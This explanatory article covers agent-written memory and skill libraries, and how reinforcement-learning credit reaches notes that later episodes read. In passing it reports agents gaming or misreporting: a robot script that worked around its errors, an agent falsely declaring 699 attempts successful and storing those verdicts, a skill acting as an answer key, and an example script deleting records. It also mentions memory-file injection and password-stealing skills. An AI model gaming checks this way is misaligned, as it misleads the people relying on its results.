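# Agent-written memory as a channel between training episodes

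## What is agent-written memory, and how does one episode reach another through it?

Agent-written memory is text or code that an AI agent saves during one task and can read during another. An AI agent here is a large language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and choose its next step without a person typing each one. The model starts every session with the same weights (the numbers set during training) and an empty context window (the text it can take in at once). Nothing carries over from the last session unless something outside the model keeps a record.

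Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on Monday to fix a bug in a web service. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, and they fail. After some searching it finds the reason: the tests need Redis, a database program, running on the same machine. It starts Redis, the tests pass, and before it finishes it adds a line to a file: the API tests require a local Redis instance. The session ends and its context window disappears, but the file stays on disk. On Tuesday the developer opens a new session and asks for an unrelated feature. The software around the model copies the file into the context window, and this time the agent starts Redis before it runs any tests. Tuesday's work goes faster because of something that happened on Monday, though nobody has changed the model. (The line about Redis comes from Anthropic, whose documentation for its coding agent Claude Code gives it as an example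 of something a user might ask the agent to remember.)

The note had to be written, stored, retrieved and used, and it could have failed at any of these stages. The agent might never have written it, might have stored it where no later session looks, or might have read it on Tuesday and ignored it. If the team had dropped Redis on Monday night, the outdated note would have done harm. Storage alone achieves little. Under the definition in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a record counts towards an agent's development only when later behaviour reuses it.

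An *episode* is one task attempt that receives its own score. The *memory bank is* the stored text or code that remains after an episode and that later episodes can read. The *writer* is the model, or the role of a model, that changes the memory bank, and the *reader* is the one that uses it to do a task. In the Redis story, one model was both writer and reader, but they can be different models.

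### The read-write loop

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the cycle into two equations. In slightly lighter notation they are:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first line, the agent has goals g and receives an input x, such as a request or the output of a command. The function R retrieves whatever seems relevant to x from the memory M, and the policy π, which is the model, uses the input, the goals and the retrieved memory to produce an action a. In the second line, the function U produces the next memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's response o and any reward-like signal r. U usually does more than append new entries. Du expects a well-designed system to summarise, merge duplicates, settle contradictions and delete.

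M appears in both lines. Monday's action helps produce the next M, which helps produce Tuesday's action, so Monday's action can influence Tuesday's without going through the weights. Mistakes travel the same way, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

Du's t counts steps inside a task. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses t to count whole episodes, and writes cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ). Here c is the *harness*, the standing instructions, memory, skill libraries and control code wrapped around the model, and H is the history of tasks, attempts and rewards so far. This second form suits agent-written memory better because the effects that matter here carry over from one scored attempt to the next.

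Neither equation specifies who decides what goes into M. Du finds three arrangements in use. Developers can hard-code a rule, such as "summarise every ten turns". They can give the model memory commands and let it decide when to use them, so the quality of the memory depends on how well the model follows instructions. Or they can train the writing itself, treating "store", "update" and "discard" as actions like any other. Reward shapes the writing directly only in the third arrangement, though training for other goals can still change how a model writes notes.

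### What agents store

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates factual memory, which holds knowledge about users and the environment, from experiential memory, which holds what the agent has learned about solving problems. The Redis line is factual, so someone can check whether it is true. The same goes for "the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY", which in Du's example an agent might distil after the user has corrected a date format three times.

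Experiential memory is more varied. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) lists trajectories, cases of success and failure, skills and high-level strategies under that heading, and these differ a good deal in how closely they follow the original event.

A *trajectory* is a step-by-step record of an attempt. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each record holds the skill involved, the task and the conditions under which the record applies, the sequence of actions, the outcome, and the source, including the episode it came from. One example links the skill of choosing product options to the trajectory of a successful purchase in a simulated web shop. A reader can imitate such a trajectory or work out why it succeeded.

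A *lesson* is a conclusion the writer draws from a trajectory, such as "check that the service is running before you debug the code". It is shorter than the trajectory and applies more widely, but it is easier to get wrong because the writer has to guess which feature of the episode led to the outcome. A lesson that leaves out the conditions it depends on may mislead a later reader on a task that only looks similar.

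An *executable skill* is code that the agent can run again, such as the JavaScript routines that the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager accumulates. An agent can call a skill directly, without having to interpret it as it would a lesson. A *skill library* is a memory bank of reusable procedures, stored as code or written instructions.

### Notes that expire and notes that last

Many agents also keep notes that they use only within a single task. The computer-use agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) has a note tool for facts, decisions, corrections and checkpoints. In one illustration, the agent records an overdue total from a spreadsheet because it will need the figure later for a report. The memory service limits these notes to the current task and session. They help the agent stay coherent over a long attempt, and if that attempt gets a single score, the score reflects any benefit from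 the notes.

Thea, the robot-agent system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), has both temporary and lasting memory, and it turns some of the first into the second. Its Task Notes hold the current goal, phase and timeline. When a task is finished, a model reads the notes and saves what is worth keeping, putting general knowledge in a file called MEMORY.md and lessons about a particular tool in that tool's own file. The harness wipes the Task Notes when a new task starts.

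The software does not always make the boundary this clear. Hu and colleagues treat short-term and long-term memory as two uses of one container, distinguished by when the agent writes and reads. For training, the distinction depends on whether a later, separately scored attempt can read the text. The same progress file is within-episode memory if the trainer scores a week of sessions as one unit, but cross-episode memory if the trainer scores each session separately.

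### What current products store and load

Claude Code has two kinds of persistent file, according to Anthropic's 2026 documentation. Users write the files named CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions. The agent itself writes the other kind, which Anthropic calls auto memory and which is on by default in local sessions. It saves four types of note:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences
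- corrections the user has made and approaches the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code does not reveal
- pointers to outside information, such as an issue tracker

Each project has a memory directory with an index, MEMORY.md, and a separate file for each topic. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. The agent opens topic files only when it needs them. If the index grows past the limit, the write still succeeds, but the software returns an error with an instruction to shorten the file, because the overflow will not be loaded in the next session. A note's position in the index can therefore determine whether it has any effect. According to Anthropic, the agent decides what to save based on whether the information would be useful in a future conversation.

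Developers who build their own agents on Claude can use a more basic mechanism. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues commands to view, create, edit or delete files in a memory directory, and the developer's application carries them out. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the directory first, record its progress, and assume that its context might vanish at any moment. For software projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends keeping a progress log and a feature checklist, and marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end check. This matters because a session that finds "done" in the log will probably move on to the next item.

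OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, uses a similar design with a smaller size limit. Persistent memory is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the software inserts index files into the model's standing instructions, up to a total of about 6,000 characters, and drops the oldest lines first if the files exceed that limit. Longer daily logs stay on disk until the agent requests them. OpenHands also labels the inserted text as untrusted, because anyone with access to the repository can edit the files and might plant malicious instructions there. That security problem is separate from the one discussed here, which concerns what the agent itself chooses to write during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

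The agent that does a task doesn't have to be the one that writes the memory. In OpenAI's *Memories*, a feature of its coding agent Codex, a background process waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns it into memory files for future sessions. Users can choose which model extracts the memories and which one consolidates them. The memories are still based on what the agent did during the task, even if it never writes a note itself.

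### How reinforcement learning assigns credit

*Reinforcement learning* trains a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model with its current weights, and the smallest actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it produces. A *reward* is a number that scores what happened, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Training runs the policy and uses the resulting rewards to adjust the weights so that the expected reward goes up.

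The usual way to make the adjustment is the *policy gradient*. Its classic form is a method called REINFORCE, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks into three factors:

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights θ to make action a more likely in situation s. G is the reward that followed, b is a baseline, roughly the reward that was expected, and the step size α is a small positive number. The update makes the action more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. The difference G − b estimates the action's *advantage*, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as how much better the action was than the policy's typical choice in that situation. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it makes the estimates less noisy without changing the average direction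 of learning.

Where does the baseline come from? An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict it, often one about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper answer, *Group Relative Policy Optimization* or GRPO. The trainer has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

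That work used groups of 64 attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports using groups of 16 to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In a group of four where two attempts succeed (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the rewards don't change the policy.

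In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Suppose the task is Monday's bug fix, and one of the two successful attempts ends with the note about Redis. The note's tokens receive +1, like every other token in that attempt. If a failed attempt had ended with a better note, that note's tokens would have received −1. *DeepSeekMath* also tries a version with a reward for each reasoning step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow it. That sum stops at the end of the output, and neither version takes account of what happens on Tuesday.

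### Changing the weights and changing the text

An episode can thus influence later ones through its reward, which can change the weights, or through its writing, which can change the memory bank. Chen and colleagues explain why developers want the second route as well. Retraining a large model after every session is too expensive, and fine-tuning it on a few recent interactions tends to erode its general abilities. Changing stored text costs little and takes effect in the next session.

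How much agent-written memory helps depends heavily on the tasks. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked sessions, where task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when researchers replaced an agent's active memory with a long context window alone. Chen and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tested agents on new tasks from the same families the agents had practised on. ReasoningBank, which distils finished episodes into short memory items and retrieves the most similar one, ended on average 2.5 percentage points above the starting agent. The gap is roughly what one would expect, since MemoryArena's later sessions depend on earlier ones, while a fresh database query can often be answered without any history.

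Stored text is also subject to the forgetting seen in weights. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent first practised tasks where it had to ask the user for missing details, then tasks where all the details were present and needless questions lowered its score. A method that rewrites a shared strategy section in the agent's instructions gained 15.5 points on the first kind of task while practising it. By the end of practice on the second kind, only 2.5 points of that gain remained.

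Many systems use both routes. Of the thirteen methods that Yang and colleagues compare, six change only external material such as memories, skills or prompts, two change only the weights, and five change both. Their own system trains the model's weights on stored trajectories. It removes a record from retrieval only after the updated model, working without that record, has passed a comparison with the old model using it.

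When both routes are open during training, they interact. The reward adjusts a policy that also writes part of the input to its own later episodes, a case of what machine-learning researchers call auto-induced distributional shift. A note may help the next attempt do the task properly, or it may merely help that attempt score well, and the weights may come to favour either kind of note. So the question is: **which of a note's later effects does training reward?**

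Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, treat adding, updating, deleting and retrieving memories as actions of a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards over time. They point out that such a policy may write a memory that slightly lowers reward now if it raises reward later. This reasoning is sound within an interaction episode, but their sum stops at T, the end of that episode, so a note's later benefit counts only if it comes before T.

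## What do skill libraries keep, and how are stored skills checked?

A skill library is the easiest kind of memory bank to check because an agent can test a stored procedure by running it before any later episode depends on it, which it can't do with a lesson such as "be careful with dates". The best-known early skill library belongs to Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools.

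### How Voyager fills its library

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built the agent on GPT-4 and never changed the model's weights, so anything it learned had to sit in stored text and code. One proposed task, together with its verdict, counts as an episode here. It runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt sets the overall aim (discover as many different things as possible), lists what the agent is carrying and what is nearby, and names the tasks it has completed or failed so far.
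2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The prompt includes relevant skills from the library and asks for code generic enough to reuse.
3. The game runs the function and returns messages, such as how many iron ingots the agent still lacks, along with any program errors.
4. A separate GPT-4 instance, the critic, reads the task and the agent's state and decides whether the task is done. If not, it suggests a correction and GPT-4 rewrites the function.
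5. If the critic approves, the system stores the function. After four rounds without approval, the agent drops the task and asks for another.

GPT-3.5 writes a description of each stored function, and an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a suggestion for solving it, and the system retrieves the five functions whose descriptions are closest in meaning to that suggestion. New functions can call old ones, so a function for making a stone shovel can become one step in a larger one.

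Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents in the comparison. Without the critic, the number of items fell by 73%. The critic checks skills before they are stored, but it also determines when the agent retries a task or moves on to a new one. Removing it took away both functions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from unchecked skills in the library.

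Wang and colleagues tested the library more directly in a second experiment. They put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it. The library mostly made it faster, reducing the average rounds per task from 26–36 to 18–21. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in 4 when given Voyager's library. So another agent could use Voyager's skills, though the size of the benefit is uncertain with only three attempts per task.

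The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. Wrongly rejecting a skill this way discards working code, and the library ends up with a broken skill if the critic wrongly approves one.

### From functions to folders

By 2026, skill libraries usually store each skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions, called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents load these folders. An agent sees every skill's name and short description from the start, opens the instructions only when a skill looks relevant, and can run its scripts without reading the code into the context window.

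Most public skills are prose, which is harder to check than code. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million public skills and were able to copy 767,430, about 60% of which consisted of a single file. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that developers can analyse code without running it, test its parts, and confine it to a sandbox (an environment with restricted access), but that none of these methods works well on natural-language instructions. To test written instructions, someone has to give them to an agent and watch what it does, and a different agent may do something else.

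### Merging and retiring skills

Voyager's library only grew, whereas EvoSkill, built by Alzubi and colleagues, chooses between whole libraries. One agent attempts practice questions, a second studies the failures and proposes a new skill or an edit, and a third writes the skill folder. The system then scores the agent with its revised library on a separate validation set and keeps the few best versions. This is a form of *bank selection*, keeping the memory bank that scored best and discarding the others.

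EvoSkill also merges libraries from independent runs. When two skills have matching names or descriptions, it keeps the one from the higher-scoring run. This rule is crude, since that run may contain the worse version of a skill. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury bulletins, the starting agent answered 60.6% exactly right, the best single run 65.8% and the merged library 67.9%. The validation set had only 17 questions, so one answer could move the score by almost six points, and Alzubi and colleagues evaluated each configuration only once. More reassuringly, a skill that EvoSkill developed on a different question set raised accuracy on the web-browsing benchmark BrowseComp from 43.5% to 48.8%. The skill, a protocol for searching thoroughly before answering, was used unedited.

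Retiring skills requires a running record for each one. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records the share of successes among the episodes that retrieved the skill. A new skill starts on *trial* and becomes *active* after enough uses. If its success rate reaches 0.7, it becomes *stable*. A stable skill whose success rate drops goes back to active, and an active skill whose rate falls below a lower threshold is removed from the library. For skills with middling success rates, a teacher model reads recent failures and writes improved variants. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning is changing the weights of the agent that reads the skills.

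Of the 318 skill retirements that Ge and colleagues recorded, 57.2% involved skills that had once been stable. They attribute this to the model improving until it no longer benefits from advice that used to help. That is plausible, but chance probably accounts for part of the pattern, because a success rate estimated from a modest number of episodes will sometimes start too high by luck and then fall. Success rates are also an indirect measure of a skill's usefulness. Every skill retrieved in a successful episode gets the same credit, even if the agent ignored it, and a useful skill for hard tasks can have a lower rate than a useless one for easy tasks.

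### A fresh agent has to reproduce the repair

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics system with a stricter test than Voyager's for adding skills to its library. Its agents write and debug programs that control robots. In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It could see the radio but kept failing to reach it. According to the log, the program was sending the robot to a spot too close to the table's edge, where collision avoidance ruled out every path. The agent rewrote the program to try approaching from other directions, and that worked.

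The agent then proposed a skill containing only the reusable part of the radio program: how to recognise this failure, when the fix applies, what to do, and optionally a sketch of the code. A new agent, the verifier, received the proposal without the first agent's conversation and attempted the original task from several starting positions. A coordinating agent admits a skill only if the verifier reproduces the success and the skill uses no forbidden commands.

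This check catches a fault that Voyager's critic could miss, which is that the agent that made the repair may know things it never wrote down. The verifier has only the proposal and what it works out for itself. But Lu and colleagues don't describe a matching attempt without the proposal, so a capable verifier might have solved the task anyway and made a useless proposal look good.

Lu and colleagues tested the contents of the library separately. After practice on 90 short tasks, ASPIRE wrote one program per task for a set of longer, unfamiliar tasks and succeeded 31% of the time with no debugging, against 4% for an earlier coding agent. The two systems differ in more than their libraries, so better evidence that the library helped is that ASPIRE's success rate rose steadily as the library grew from empty to the full 90 tasks' worth. On a physical robot with a different body, they compared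 attempts with and without three skills they had selected from simulation. With the skills, successes rose from 13 in 20 to 19 for lifting a can, and from 0 to 11 for opening a drawer. The robot placed a bowl on a plate every time, with or without the skills.

The need for a library also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 99% on ten shorter tasks when it started with an empty library and was free to debug, so stored skills could add little there. ASPIRE checks each skill only when adding it to the library. Lu and colleagues warn that entries may go stale or mislead the agent on a new task, and that the library needs repeated checks and pruning.

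### Skills that nobody checked

*SkillsBench* measures the effect of skills that agents write without any such test. The benchmark has 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science, and a fixed program checks whether each attempt passes. In the main comparison, agents tried every task with and without skills that human contributors supplied. Those skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software.

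For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues added a condition with self-written skills. A *creator* session received the task instructions and a guide to writing skills, with orders to write skills for this type of task and not to solve it. A fresh *solver* session then attempted the task with only those skills. All three agents did worse than with no skills at all:

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Human-curated |
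|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Bad advice is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues read a small sample of transcripts chosen for their extreme results. In 10 of the 12 transcripts from Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the new skills, so their content cannot have affected the outcome. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one trial, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the task needed.

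Bad advice did turn up, however. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the creator wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and built a conversion into a script. The solver ran the script without question and gave an answer a thousand times off. The human-curated skill for the same task warned against assuming millimetres. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the failure may say as much about an ambiguous task as about the skill.)

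The gap between the last two columns also needs some care, because two of Li and colleagues' choices favour the human-curated column. They rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and they picked skills of well above average quality. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the tasks and found that the benefit shrank substantially when agents had to decide whether to load the curated skills, and shrank again when irrelevant skills were included alongside them.

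On an earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues discuss, agents with self-written skills scored just 1.3 points below the no-skills baseline. Neither version shows an average benefit from these skills. The difference between the two results doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills, because both the models and the tasks changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts only 79 tasks shared between the current 87 and an earlier set of 86, and some of those have new instructions.

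### Why it worked in Minecraft

The most important difference between Voyager and *SkillsBench* is probably that Voyager stored a function only after running it, whereas the creator in *SkillsBench* wrote its advice before anyone had attempted the task. Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that self-written skills have succeeded in restricted settings where running the code gives clear feedback, but that this success has not yet carried over to open-ended work without a comparable cycle of practice and checking.

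Checking whether a skill worked is unusually informative in Minecraft. If the agent tries to craft a stone shovel, the shovel either appears in its inventory or doesn't, and the recipe is the same in every new world. An analyst's spreadsheet work is harder to check because a report can look finished but have the wrong units, and next month's file may have a different layout. Voyager also put retrieved skills directly into the prompt, so the model was unlikely to overlook them.

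Self-written skills can be useful in open-ended work. EvoSkill's skills helped with Treasury documents and web searches, but the system could score each new version against correct answers. No experiment has changed only the check while keeping the writer and tasks the same, so we can only estimate how much of the difference comes from checking.

### What a check can establish

People often say that a skill "works" when they mean one of four different things:

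- **The code ran.** It finished without an error.
- **The task passed.** The result met the test for that episode.
- **The skill works on other tasks.** It gives good results in the later situations its description covers.
- **The skill does only what it says.** It has no effects beyond those in its description.

Suppose an agent has to work out how much customers paid in March from a file of invoices. Its script crashes on three rows with no date, so the agent adds a line that deletes those rows from the file. The script then adds up the fifth column for March and gets the right total, because the undated invoices were still unpaid. The agent stores the script under the description "totals paid invoices for any month".

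In March, the script ran and passed a test that checked only the total. In April, the accounts department adds a column to the file, so the fifth column, which the script reads, now contains tax. The script returns a wrong total without an error. It has also deleted three unpaid invoices from the company's records, though its description does not mention deletion.

In real cases too, a recorded pass is only as reliable as the test behind it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of agents that program robots and laboratory equipment, cite a script for a liquid-handling robot that ran cleanly only because it had worked around its errors instead of carrying out the instructed steps. They also describe an agent that had to build its own test of success, which it calibrated on 16 attempts. It then used the test to declare 699 later attempts successful,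 but 91% of them had failed. The agent saved those verdicts in memory as facts and scored 4.6%, while two other runs of the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

To find out whether a skill works elsewhere, someone has to try it on tasks its writer did not practise on. Piao, Wang and Chen's *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) tested 21 skills that had improved results on practice tasks, and only 5 kept the full improvement on held-out tasks.

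Unwanted side effects are harder to test for, because a test usually checks only the few things that should change. In one robot simulator that the survey covers, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. Those runs used trained robot controllers, not stored skills, but the success tests missed side effects for the same reason. Deliberate deception is the extreme case. Jiang and colleagues report 1,184 malicious skills in one public marketplace, including some that were described as doing ordinary jobs but stole passwords. For an agent's own skills, restricting permissions helps more than adding another test of the answer. With read-only access to the invoice file, the March script would have failed when it tried to delete the rows.

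### How the entrance rule shapes the library

The systems' rules would handle the same invoice script differently. A critic like Voyager's would approve it because the March total is correct. A fresh verifier like ASPIRE's could follow the stored instructions on the March file, get the same total and approve it too, unless its trial runs happened to vary the columns. The script would lower EvoSkill's validation score if the validation set included an April question. SkillForge would admit the script and retire it after enough failures. None of these rules would detect the deleted invoices unless somebody added them to the test.

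Over many episodes, the rules for storing skills shape what a library contains. Voyager stores only successes, so four failed attempts at a task add no advice about what went wrong. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) describes a system that also draws skills from failures and tests its warnings about common traps by retrying them in the environment. ASPIRE's rule favours repairs that an agent can explain completely in writing. A small validation set favours fixes for common mistakes and may never test a skill for a rare emergency.

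The rule also affects what the agent writes next, even when its weights stay fixed. EvoSkill's proposing agent reads a log of its earlier proposals and their scores, so it can adjust to whatever scores well on the validation set. Voyager's prompts include skills that the critic has already approved, which serve as examples for new ones. When developers train the writing agent with reinforcement learning, the rule can also shape its weights.

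One of the few clear wins for self-written skills in *SkillsBench* came on a task to stop parts of a web page from jumping around as it loaded. The creator's skill named the exact components at fault, listed the page elements that the test would inspect and gave an order for the fixes. The solver passed every time with this skill and never with the human-curated one, which contained only general guidance and measuring tools. Li and colleagues call the self-written skill an answer key. They prohibit such content in the human-curated skills and reject any that contain expected outputs or file names specific to the task. If a library admitted skills based only on whether they raised the score on their original task, this one would have ranked at the top.

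## When does training reward a note for its effect on later episodes?

An entrance rule applies to skills that an agent has already written. Whether training makes the agent more likely to write them depends on which scores the trainer attaches to writing them.

Suppose an agent goes through two episodes in a row. It normally scores 1 for success and 0 for failure in each. In episode 1 the agent can write a note, but the effort lowers its expected score in that episode by 0.05. In episode 2 it succeeds with probability 0.70 if the memory bank contains the note and 0.40 if it doesn't.

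Under *own-episode credit*, the trainer reinforces an action using only the score of the episode that contains it, so writing the note is worth −0.05. Under *cross-episode credit*, the trainer also counts the scores of later episodes, so writing the note is worth −0.05 + 0.30 = +0.25. Under *bank selection*, the trainer ignores individual actions and runs episode 2 twice, once with the note in the bank and once without it. The trainer then keeps the bank that scored better, or tosses a coin if they tie, and so keeps the bank with the note with probability 0.65.

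### Why the later score drops out

With own-episode credit, and leaving out the step size and the agent's other actions in episode 1, the policy-gradient update for the two episodes is

Δθ ∝ (R₁ − b₁) ∇ log π(w) + (R₂ − b₂) ∇ log π(a | M)

Here w is the agent's choice to write or not, M is the bank that episode 2 inherits, and a is what the agent does in episode 2. R₁ and R₂ are the two scores, and b₁ and b₂ are their baselines. The choice to write appears only in the first term, which does not include R₂. If one weight sets the log-odds of writing, and the agent currently writes with probability p, the expected push on that weight is p(1 − p) × (−0.05). Adding R₂ to the first term would change the push to p(1 − p) × 0.25.

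The second term might still seem to indirectly reward writing the note, because R₂ tends to be higher when the bank contains the note. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, raises this worry about a similar case. Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that receives the 10 points gets far more reward than it expected, so perhaps training reinforces whatever policy leads to such days.

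The inherited 10 points don't change the direction of learning. Suppose half the days are good and the agent is equally likely to take or give. The average reward, used as the baseline, is then 5.5. On a good day, taking brings 11 and giving brings 10, which are 5.5 and 4.5 above the baseline. Training pushes both actions up, but one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely, so only the 1-point difference matters, and it favours taking. On a bad day, taking brings 1 and giving brings 0. Both are below the baseline, but the 1-point difference still favours taking.

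The general version is short. Let V(M) be the average score that the agent gets with bank M. This part of R₂ is the same whatever the agent does in episode 2, so it comes outside the average:

E[(V(M) − b₂) ∇ log π(a | M)] = (V(M) − b₂) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | M) = (V(M) − b₂) · ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero, so V(M) adds nothing to the expected gradient. The rest of R₂ is how much better or worse than V(M) a particular attempt did, and the agent learns from it which actions work well with the bank it has. Own-episode credit can therefore train the agent to use notes well without rewarding it for writing them.

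This holds on average when the trainer samples actions from the current policy and the baseline doesn't depend on the action, but noise in a single batch can push the probability of writing either way. Agents trained like this may still write useful notes. Writing may help within the same episode, and the weights that control writing also control much else, so training on other behaviour can shift it. Carlsmith similarly argues that a model rewarded only for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes could still end up wanting gold coins over all time, if pursuing that goal earns enough reward within the ten minutes.

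Carlsmith distinguishes what a developer calls an episode from the "incentivized episode", the period over which an action's consequences can influence the weight updates. The two often coincide, but some fairly ordinary training practices make the incentivized episode longer.

### Counting the later score

The most direct way to lengthen the period over which a write is rewarded is to add later scores to its reward. *Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) gives a formal model in which this happens automatically, since memory is part of the state and the discounted sum of rewards has no fixed end, so a write affects every later return. The paper's own agent keeps its language model frozen and improves through what it stores and retrieves, so the paper describes the credit but does not yet use it to train a writer. With a discount factor γ between episodes, the write in the example is worth −0.05 + 0.30γ,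 which is positive when γ exceeds one-sixth.

The note's effect is hard to measure because a single episode 2 ends in success or failure, and the note only changes the odds. Even if a trainer knew exactly how much reward was lost in episode 1 by writing the note, it would take about 20 attempts at episode 2 with the note and 20 without before the expected difference of 0.30 in success rate was twice its standard error. Real notes are harder to evaluate, since *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a write's value may not show until a hundred or more steps later, after rounds of summarising and pruning. *MemQ* (2026) describes one response to this delay, a system that records which memories contributed to which later ones and passes credit back along those links. The credit depends on the number of links between two memories, not the time between them.

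### When every attempt inherits the same bank

GRPO makes it harder to reward a note for its effect on later episodes because its baseline is the group's average score. Suppose ten attempts at episode 2 all read one shared memory bank. Without the note, about four succeed, and each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. With the note, about seven succeed, and the advantages become about +0.65 and −1.53. In both cases, the ten advantages add up to zero. The note raises the average score, but the baseline rises by the same amount, so subtracting it removes the benefit.

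The cancellation is incomplete. We can see from the numbers that the note changes the size of individual advantages. Also, some attempts may use the note while others ignore it, and if those that use it succeed more often, training reinforces using it. But a trainer can't learn from this group whether the note was worth writing, because every attempt in it had the note.

To credit a note for its later effects, a trainer has to compare attempts that wrote different notes. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairness problem this creates. It trains over sequences of up to 32 conversation sessions and scores the memory with questions about the conversation. The unit of training is the whole sequence, so a session is not an episode in the sense used here. By session 20, each attempt in a group has built a different memory bank. If one attempt then answers badly, the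 cause may be what it wrote in session 20, something it inherited from session 3, or a later update that overwrote a good entry. Comparing it with the other attempts doesn't separate these causes.

Yan and colleagues save the memory bank as it stood just before a chosen session, then rerun only that session several times from the saved copy. The reruns differ only in what happened during the session, so their average score is a fair baseline for the writes made in it. Yan and colleagues combine this local comparison with a global one that scores the final bank, because the local scores are computed right after the session and don't reflect later changes to the entries.

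Comparing attempts can't show a note's effect if the whole group shares one memory bank, and the effect is hard to isolate if the banks diverged long ago and now differ in other ways. In the two-episode example, a clean comparison would start every attempt from the same bank, have only some of them write the note, and then run episode 2 for each.

### Keeping the better bank

Bank selection avoids the baseline problem by comparing whole banks. With one trial each, the bank with the note wins if it succeeds and the other fails, which has probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42. The two tie with probability 0.46, and the bank with the note survives half of the ties, so its total chance of surviving is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. In general, if the banks succeed with probabilities p and q, the first survives with probability ½ + (p − q)/2. With five trials each, the bank with the note survives with probability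 of about 0.83.

The rule counts only the scores that the trainer includes in the comparison. If the trainer compares only episode 2 scores, the 0.05 that the bank with the note loses in episode 1 for writing it has no effect on selection. If the trainer adds the scores of both episodes, and episode 1 is otherwise the same for both banks, that loss breaks every tie against the note. The bank with the note then survives with probability 0.42, even though it is better by 0.25 on average, because selection on a single trial depends on which bank scores higher and not on the size of the difference.

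EvoSkill already works this way, and in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026), candidate attempts write to separate banks and only the selected bank carries over. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) test the idea in more detail in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Their agent stores its successful trajectories and retrieves similar ones as examples for new tasks. Separate runs of the same procedure produced noticeably better and worse collections, so the researchers grew five banks in parallel. After 10, 20, 40 tasks and so on, they replaced the worst bank with a copy of the best, judged by success since the last check.

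The gains over simply accumulating successes were small. The success rate rose from 89% to 91% on ALFWorld (household tasks played through text), fell from 79% to 78% on database queries, and stayed at 64% on a crafting game. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute some temporary dips to early checks that used too few tasks, as we would expect from the 0.65 in the example.

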